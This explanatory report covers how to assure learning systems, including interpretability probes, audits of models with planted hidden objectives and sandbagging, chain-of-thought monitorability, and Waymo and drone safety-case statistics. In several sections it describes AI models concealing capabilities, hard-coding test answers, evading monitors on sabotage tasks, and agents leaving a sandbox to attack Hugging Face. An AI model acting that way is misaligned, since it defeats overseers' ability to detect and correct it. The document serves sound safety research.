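A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To build a probe that detects cables, researchers record the activations h at one layer for images with and without cables, then look for weights w that make the weighted sum w·h high when there is a cable and low when there isn't. Taylor and colleagues built probes for deception in a similar way, using activations recorded after they told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character. A probe that works on new examples shows that the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it.

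Suppose one layer of the drone's network contains a number c, which is 1 if there is a cable, and a number s, which is 1 if there is a shadow. The drone brakes when 0.1c + 0.9s is more than 0.5. On a sunny test range, both are 1, so the sum is 1 and the drone brakes. Under cloud, s is 0, so the sum is 0.1 and the drone hits the cable, even though c is still 1 and a probe can read it perfectly.

A causal intervention would expose the fault before that happened. Researchers change an activation while the network is running and observe the output. If they set c to 0 on the sunny range, the sum is 0.9 and the drone still brakes, but if they set s to 0, it doesn't brake. In a real network, researchers usually add a whole pattern of activations, which is called steering, or remove one. Such a result supports a causal claim, at least for the inputs they tried. But the change can push the network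 into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

Probes can find only what somebody thought to look for, but a feature dictionary can be learned without labels. The dictionary is usually a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate the model's activations h as a weighted sum of thousands of fixed patterns d, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Only a few of the weights f are nonzero at any one time. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each pattern and name it, or use a language model to do so.

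The names given to features are guesses. When Taylor and colleagues applied a feature dictionary to the model from which Cedar was made, the most active feature during capability tests had a label about refusing unethical requests. The model had not explicitly refused anything, but an auditor could easily have taken the label as a sign of deliberate underperformance. The features also add up to only an approximation of the model's internal activity, so whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct goes unexamined.

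The remaining method is to read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. It takes the least skill, but it has its own problems.

### Scoring the methods on planted faults

Researchers can't score a detector on ordinary models, because they don't know which ones have hidden faults. So they train a fault into a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is.

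In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access helps, but the result doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability (the study of how a network works internally) and how much from searching the training data. No team examined a model without a hidden objective, so the exercise gave no false-alarm rate.

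In the game that Taylor and colleagues describe, the UK's AI Security Institute included benign models alongside models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed what they could do. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five strange habits to confuse detectors. A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and deception probes, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%.

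| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three benign models. It was confident that Cedar was the only one anybody should deploy. In the second phase it caught Cedar but let Oak go, and it still accused two benign models. (The team probably exaggerated some of its probabilities to meet the winning thresholds.)

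The probes did better than these verdicts suggest. Their scores were clearly raised for Cedar on many tasks, more consistently than for any other model. But the blue team wasn't sure the probes were detecting deception rather than something else, so it relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores also looked high until the team compared them with a larger sample of ordinary chat. When the team told Oak to underperform, one probe's score didn't rise, which showed that the probe didn't work on that model.

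Training the models worked better than reading their internals. The blue team restored Cedar's hidden ability by training it on one correct answer to a task. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but training after the game raised Oak's score on them by 35 percentage points. Some benign models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a practice game) and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

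Sheshadri and colleagues ran many more audits by replacing the human auditors with a language-model agent. They trained 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained each version not to admit to its habit. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the habit. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

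With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On models that had received the stronger kind, these tools reduced success by 3 to 4 points. Success was only 22.3% overall with a tool that steered models towards honesty, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these.

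Some of these failures were the investigating agent's fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A feature dictionary pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have found the cheating with the same evidence. Since all 56 models had a planted habit, these runs don't give a false-alarm rate for models without one either.

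### What a detector's silence is worth

Suppose a detector flags 80% of bad models (for the drone, perhaps a network that brakes for shadows) and 5% of good ones. It passes 95% of good models and 20% of bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is good by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Odds of 4 to 1 would become 19 to 1, about the same gain as from a favourable report by an outside assessor with an 80% chance of finding a problem if there is one.

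An alarm has a larger effect. It multiplies the odds that the network is bad by 0.80/0.05 = 16, which would raise them from 1:4 to 4:1.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a network is good because the detector misses one bad network in five. Eliminating false alarms would raise the factor only from 4.75 to 5, while halving the misses would double it to 9.5. To multiply the odds by about 1,000, the detector would have to miss no more than one bad network in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, by the arithmetic used for flight hours, the manufacturer would need to plant about 3,000 bad networks and the detector would have to catch every one.

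The 80% detection rate is an estimate. If it came from catching 16 of 20 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 56% to 94%. A negative result would then multiply the odds by between about 2 and 17.

### From planted faults to natural ones

These figures also assume that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted faults may be easier to find. Brief training on one habit changes a small part of the network that researchers can often read, while a fault that develops over a long training run may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues give reasons why natural faults could be harder or easier to find. A model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities in pursuit of some goal. But Cedar's trainers taught it to fail by reflex, whereas a natural sandbagger might have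 to work out when and how to fail, and might leave traces of that reasoning.

Catch rates vary widely even among planted faults. In the AuditBench experiments, average success across all tools was 51.3% for the training method whose models were easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. If the imaginary detector's 80% catch rate fell in the same proportion, to about 35%, finding nothing would multiply the odds that the fault is absent by only 1.5. *How to train your model organism* (2026) traces some of the variation to how often the planted bias appears in a model's reasoning. The more often it appeared, the more often an auditor without white-box tools found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A detector that scores well on models that mention their bias may fail on a model that never mentions it.

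After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended a monitoring system in which classifiers check the model's activations at every token (roughly, every word) and pass suspicious ones to automated investigators. This adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When OpenAI replayed the attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

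The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to that same attack. Better evidence comes from an incident in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. But calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many incidents the system missed, and nobody can count those without another way of finding them. The investigators also read the model's reasoning and actions, so the result can't be credited to the activation classifiers alone.

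An assessor who needs a number should probably use the catch rate for the tested models whose planted faults were hardest to find, though natural faults could be even harder to find.

### Reading what the model writes

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, or CoT. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a CoT could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

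Reasoning is faithful if it includes what led to the answer. Measuring this requires knowing the cause in advance, so researchers again plant one. *How to train your model organism* counts how often a model's reasoning explicitly uses its planted bias in cases where the model chose the answer that the bias favours. Suppose the drone's mission planner has a planted preference for short routes, which makes it choose a dangerous short route 100 times. If its reasoning mentions the preference in 60 of those cases, a monitor that looks for the preference only in the reasoning will miss the other 40. A written plan to break a rule is therefore much stronger evidence that the agent will break it than the absence of a plan is that it won't.

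In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on such control and Sol 16.1%. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

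OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour would explain this, but the number of flags would also halve if the model misbehaved as often as before and the monitor caught half as much of it. The decline in monitorability therefore makes the lower number of flags harder to interpret.

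Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's safety tests, OpenAI added a related concession that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It said readers should weigh that absence together with the remaining failures, signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. It also revised a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, to stress that the measure covers only what the model writes. Used this way, evidence from inside the model mostly helps readers judge how far to trust the behavioural results.

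OpenAI also reported no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that the card's claims that the model can't do this seem unjustified.

Training can destroy the value of written reasoning as evidence. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often assigns the rewards. If the grader can see the reasoning and penalises bad intentions, a model can raise its score by dropping them or by no longer writing them down. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the reasoning, and its guidelines of September 2026 recommend hiding it from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

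The policy has failed in practice. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen and scored the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such training may produce misleading reasoning that makes deliberate misbehaviour look accidental. An assessor who wants to rely on a model's reasoning therefore also needs the training records to check what the graders could see.

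New model designs may leave less written reasoning to read. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing it down. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (Fortune, 2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

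### Can interpretability certify that a model is safe?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that AI's opacity keeps it out of many safety-critical uses because developers cannot fully set limits on its behaviour. He hopes better interpretability would change this. The reasoning behind such hopes is that a deceptive model can easily say what people want to hear, but faking its internal workings would be much harder.

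Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks people rightly see that behavioural tests fall far short of proof but forget to hold interpretability to the same standard. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them make errors even when the model isn't hiding anything. It is especially hard to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception, because a researcher who finds none may have missed it, and nobody can say whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

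In the comments under the post, one reader suggested getting round this by running only the part of the model that people understand, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far seemed to account for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda also doubted that a model people understood to 99.9% would be safe, because many pieces that make sense separately might combine in unexpected ways. If the suggestion worked, inspection would provide something close to a guarantee, but nobody understands models well enough to carry it out.

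Nanda still sees a use for interpretability, but he expects neither it nor behavioural testing to give high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people, and he wants developers to combine many imperfect methods. A probe and a behavioural test may miss different models, in which case using both would catch more than using either alone. White-box evidence could then serve as one leg of a certification argument, meaning a line of argument that supports the same claim as the others but has its own evidence and assumptions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team stopped trying to understand whole models and turned to methods that researchers can check on concrete tasks. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

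This more modest use suits the drone well. The manufacturer only has to show that braking depends on the cable and not on its shadow, which it can test by intervention on thousands of images. It doesn't have to show that the network contains no deception. It still has to identify the cable signal correctly and think of cues other than shadows that the network might be using.

Evidence from inside a model also has to convince people other than those who found it. Another commenter on Nanda's post doubted that such evidence would persuade others that a model was deceptive. The sandbagging game partly supports this doubt, since the blue team did not trust its own probe scores, which correctly pointed to Cedar.

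## Evidence from real use

A collision is easier to interpret than a probe score. Once the drone inspects bridges for paying customers, its service history records its flight hours and collisions.

Customers send the drone to whichever bridges they need to inspect, so it can encounter places and lighting that a team choosing the conditions on a test range might never have thought of.

### What makes a record usable

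An assessor has to know how much the system was used. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked for driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They found 64 involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and 41 involving its former rival Cruise. These counts don't show which fleet crashed more often per mile, because only Waymo had published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

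Failure reports have to be complete. If customers report only half of the drone's collisions, 300,000 hours without a reported collision show only that it collides less than once in 50,000 hours. The drone could record its own impacts, but a log that stops when the battery breaks loose would miss the worst ones.

The system also has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the hours behind any reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. If five versions of the drone's network each fly 60,000 hours without a collision, the manufacturer can show only that each version collides less than once in 20,000 hours.

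The same goes for the operating domain, although an assessor can give some weight to evidence from an old domain when judging a system in a new one. In a worked example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has completed 200 scenarios in a new domain without a failure. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain raise confidence in the car from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Beyond that, more old-domain scenarios add almost nothing, because confidence is limited mainly by what the assessor believed about the car beforehand and how sure they are that the new domain is no harder than the old one.

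### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo probably has the largest record of operating a learning agent among people. It reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with police records and mileage for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

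| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The ranges are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 183 and 80) and account only for random variation in those counts. They would be wider if they also accounted for errors in the human benchmark.

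*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier versions of this comparison, which Waymo's researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 80% lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. A second study covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

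Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, so they provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models with modern safety aids, which suggests that newer cars explain little of the difference.

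The IIHS study is the most independent of these, although it still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with missing descriptions, which left 736. They judged that people would or might have reported 22% of these to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with known nonfatal injuries were 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

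There is much less evidence for each type of crash. The same study found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could have been from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 there was more data, and Waymo counted nine crashes in which a cyclist reported an injury, when human drivers would have had about 65.

### Is the comparison fair?

Crash rates are hard to compare because companies and people report crashes differently. Waymo has to tell the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about every crash in which somebody alleges an injury, while the police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to include the missing crashes, using a national estimate that may be wrong for a particular city. Without this correction, the reduction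 in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The choice of roads has a bigger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the one used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to dense neighbourhoods, where people crash more often. The benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues covers the whole urban area, including roads where Waymo may seldom drive. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was still 76% below this lower benchmark. The advantage seems real, but its size depends a good deal on which human drivers are used for comparison.

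Neither benchmark can be adjusted for every difference in driving conditions, because nobody records how many miles people drive at each hour or in each kind of weather. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). This is a good reason not to apply the result to other roads. A 2026 NHTSA recall notice describes a software fault that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix. More driving on surface streets could not have ruled out this fault.

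About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with an injury.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept it as a useful benchmark but point out that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo sometimes uses a stricter standard, a model of an attentive driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).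 The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's model, so it has the same weakness as other simulations.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo has fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number in Waymo's 50 million miles was 1.1, and Waymo had none. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none over that distance. Over 271 million miles the expected number rises to about six, but Waymo doesn't yet publish fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. For now, the three crashes with serious injury or death are the closest substitute.

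The most important objection for certification is that Waymo keeps changing its software but adds up the miles from every release. Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine versions when they study safety technology, and that splitting the miles would make each result less certain. This is a fair answer to whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far, but an authority has to decide about the next release. Waymo itself approves each release through a separate safety case and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether that process works.

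### A fault that appeared only in service

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus and then drove past it while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had already programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on.

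Waymo says it evaluates every new configuration before release, so that evaluation evidently missed the fault. Its fleet monitoring detected the first known case about a week after most cars had received the release. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and later recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

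No injury or airbag statistic would have revealed this fault, because nobody had been hurt. Much of the outside evidence came from video cameras on the buses, which Waymo didn't control. Blad reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes by late January 2026 and that the passes continued after the recall.

On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car broke the same rule as in September, but this time after a person gave it the wrong answer. A service history therefore covers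 the whole operation, including its remote staff, and distinguishing the causes of violations requires investigating each one, not just counting them.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said every affected car had it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

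Some failures affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The usual formula treats every mile as an independent trial, but a thousand cars running the same software through the same power cut are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A fleet can also drive millions of miles without meeting such an event. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses one form of dependence between trials by adding a separate probability that one failure will directly follow another.

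### Near misses as earlier signals

The school-bus violations were warnings that came before any collision. The drone's manufacturer could look for similar warnings by recording every flight in which the drone makes an unplanned pass within half a metre of an obstacle.

Suppose the drone collides once for every 100 such near misses. Then a rate below one collision in 100,000 hours corresponds to a rate below one near miss in 1,000 hours. Flying 3,000 hours without a near miss would support that claim with 95% confidence, which is a hundredth of the flying needed to demonstrate the collision rate directly.

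The saving depends entirely on the ratio of near misses to collisions, which the manufacturer can estimate only by observing both. A new network may also change the ratio. For example, a drone using it might keep further away from concrete pillars, which cause most of the near misses, but still fly into cables as often as before. Cables are a particular problem because a drone that fails to see one may pass within a few centimetres of it and record nothing. An independent way to record near misses, like the cameras on the school buses, would help.

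Near misses are therefore much better evidence of a problem than of safety. A sudden increase is reason to investigate even if nobody knows the ratio of near misses to accidents, but a decrease could mean either that the drone is safer or that it has stopped detecting near misses.

For driverless cars under test, the nearest equivalent is a disengagement, when a human driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements from Waymo's road tests, during which the company kept updating the software. They concluded that the models could help plan tests if engineers also checked the accuracy of the predictions and recalibrated them. This modest use is probably the right one, because the number of disengagements also depends on how cautious the human drivers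 are.

### Adding what the assessor already believed

Bayesian inference takes into account what the assessor knew about the drone before it flew, which simply counting hours without a collision does not. The assessor gives each possible collision rate a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well that rate fits the flight record. However, nobody can justify a specific probability for every possible rate, and a curve chosen for convenience may unintentionally give too much probability to low rates.

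Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, and calculates the least favourable result consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents this as a way to keep the rigour of Bayesian methods while reducing the risk of accidental misuse.

Suppose that proofs, development records and inspection together justify a probability t that the drone has no fault that could cause a collision. The assessor doesn't say how the remaining probability, 1 − t, is spread over possible collision rates, so the method makes the assumption least favourable to the claim that the rate is below b. It places all of the remaining probability just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as a false claim allows. Probability placed below b would support the claim, and a few thousand clean hours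 would almost eliminate any placed far above b.

A drone without the fault is certain to complete n hours without a collision. A drone with a rate just above b does so with a probability of about e^(−bn). By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence in the claim after n clean hours is

t / (t + (1 − t)e^(−bn))

For the drone, b is 1/100,000. The middle column of this table gives the clean hours needed to reach 95% confidence:

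| Starting probability t | If t is the probability of no fault | If t is the probability that the rate is at most a tenth of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75,000 | 83,000 |
| 0.7 | 210,000 | 233,000 |
| 0.5 | 294,000 | 327,000 |
| 0.1 | 514,000 | 571,000 |

Strong earlier evidence can cut the 300,000 hours that testing alone requires by three quarters, but a starting belief that perfection is only 50% likely cuts them by almost nothing. Unlike the 95% from testing, this 95% is the probability that the claim is true given what the assessor believed at the start, so a critic who rejects that belief can reject the result.

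The critic's objection would be reasonable if t referred to the drone's neural network, because it is hard to believe that a network trained on photographs will never miss a cable, however good its development records are. A fault-free monitor and braking program is much more plausible, but the monitor's sensor can still miss things. The last column therefore uses a weaker assumption, that the collision rate is probably at most a tenth of the claimed limit b. We then need enough clean hours to distinguish a rate of b/10 from b, instead of zero from b. This replaces e^(−bn) with e^(−0.9bn) and requires about 11% more hours.

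If the assessor states only a 90% belief that the collision rate is at most b, which is the claim itself, the flights add no confidence in the worst case. The worst case consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at b and the other 10% just above it. Drones with these two rates are almost equally likely to produce a clean record of any length, so the record can't be used to distinguish them. After a million clean hours the confidence is still 90%. To gain confidence from service, the assessor needs a reason to believe that the drone's collision rate is clearly below b.

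In the no-fault version, a single collision caused by the drone reduces confidence in the claim to zero, because it proves that there is a fault and leaves only the belief placed on rates just above b. An assessor who thinks that too harsh has to start again with a justified belief about small but nonzero rates, not one chosen after seeing the collision.

### Starting with small exposures

An agent can't build a service history until an authority permits it to operate, so an authority that requires this history first will never get it. Granting permission without it exposes the public to a risk that nobody has measured.

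*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests a way out of this circle, using the Airbus A320 as its example. By then, these airliners had completed more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000, too few for a reasonable extrapolation to 62 million. But at certification, the authority needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

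Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini turned this idea into a method for autonomous vehicles. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum probability of operating without a failure over a limited future period, and the operator expands the service in stages to match that probability.

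The reasoning works for the drone even if nobody knows the collision rate λ of a faulty one. Suppose the probability of no fault is 0.9 and the drone has flown r hours without a collision. If λ is very low, the drone is unlikely to collide in the next stage. If it is very high, the drone would almost certainly have collided already. The most dangerous value lies between these extremes, and a calculation can find it. The probability of a collision in the next m hours is

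(1 − t)e^(−λr)(1 − e^(−λm)) / (t + (1 − t)e^(−λr))

After 1,000 clean hours, this probability is at most about 0.4% for the next 100 hours, 2.6% for the next 1,000 and 7.3% for the next 10,000, whatever the value of λ. The manufacturer could therefore double the total hours at each stage and accept a risk of at most 2.6% each time. Seven doublings would bring the total to 128,000 hours, more than the 75,000 that the drone's claim requires. The overall chance of a collision stays below 10% because the probability of a fault is only 10%.

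The first stage is the weak point because it has no service history and only the 10% limits its risk. The manufacturer can make a collision less harmful by starting at closed sites with no people below. But those flights support a claim only about closed sites, and the first flight over a busy road takes the drone into a new operating domain.

When a service expands, the system and its operating conditions often change along with the amount of exposure. Teoh and colleagues cite figures showing that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. The software changed repeatedly during those years. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to start driverless service in four new cities, at first only for employees, and was testing a new type of car with a human specialist on board. These precautions reduce the possible harm. However, the bootstrapping calculation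 assumes that the next stage is a longer run of the same system in the same conditions. An operator would want to rely on the calculation when moving to a new city or car, but either change breaks that assumption.

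## Building one argument from different kinds of evidence

The calculation for expanding the drone's service in stages began with a 90% probability that the drone has no fault. An assessor who uses that figure has to explain how a proof, some training records and a few measurements of a network's internals together justify it. Engineers present this explanation in an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety.

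### The parts of an assurance case

The case starts with a top claim, such as a claim about the drone's collision rate in its operating domain. This claim is divided into subclaims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support directly. Every step includes its assumptions and the reason the lower level supports the level above.

One subclaim might be that the monitor's range sensor misses fewer than one in 1,000 steel cables at 12 metres. The evidence is a log of 3,000 test approaches in which the sensor detected every cable. The approaches are a fair sample of the cables and light that the drone will meet, so 3,000 approaches without a miss give 95% confidence in the subclaim. One assumption is that operators keep the sensor clean. An assessor who received only the log would have to guess the subclaim, the reasoning and the assumptions.

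Engineers usually draw the case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, claims are called goals and pieces of evidence are called solutions. Other symbols show the strategy for dividing a goal, the context in which it applies and the assumptions behind it. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), from City University and the consultancy Adelard, has three main kinds of node. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument node as the rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim. The notation matters much less than whether somebody has written the reasons down.

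### Why adaptive systems need a written argument

*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) argues that every certification rests on an argument, but that standards usually specify only the evidence and leave the claims and reasoning implicit. This makes it hard to tell whether the evidence serves its purpose. For example, Rushby asked whether a high test coverage score shows that the tests are good or that the requirements are.

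Leaving the argument implicit works in conservative fields, where a standard can include lessons from earlier systems. Rushby expected it to work less well in fields where innovation moves faster than experience accumulates. Adaptive systems pose a further problem. DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, called for complete requirements, and designers can't write those if they deliberately leave some behaviour to be learned in flight.

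Rushby instead proposed showing that the software preserves safety, whether or not it matches a full specification. An engineer might prove that a controller is safe for any values of its learned parameters. Learning would then affect only how well the controller performs. A controller that adapts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash might need less evidence, but the designers would have to show that it almost never starts adapting by mistake.

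He also acknowledged that certifiers would give up a fixed standard's guarantee of a minimum amount of work, and that a large argument can look convincing and still contain serious flaws.

### The drone's case in full

Evidence can be complementary, with each piece supporting a different subclaim, or multi-legged, with several lines of argument supporting the same claim. A complementary argument can fail if one subclaim is false, while a multi-legged argument can still support its claim after one line of argument fails, provided the others don't depend on the same mistake.

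The manufacturer might begin with these complementary subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stops in time if the monitor receives a correct distance early enough | Proof of the braking logic | It covers every speed and distance in the operating domain | Braking of at least 5 m/s², a delay of at most 0.2 seconds, a stationary obstacle |
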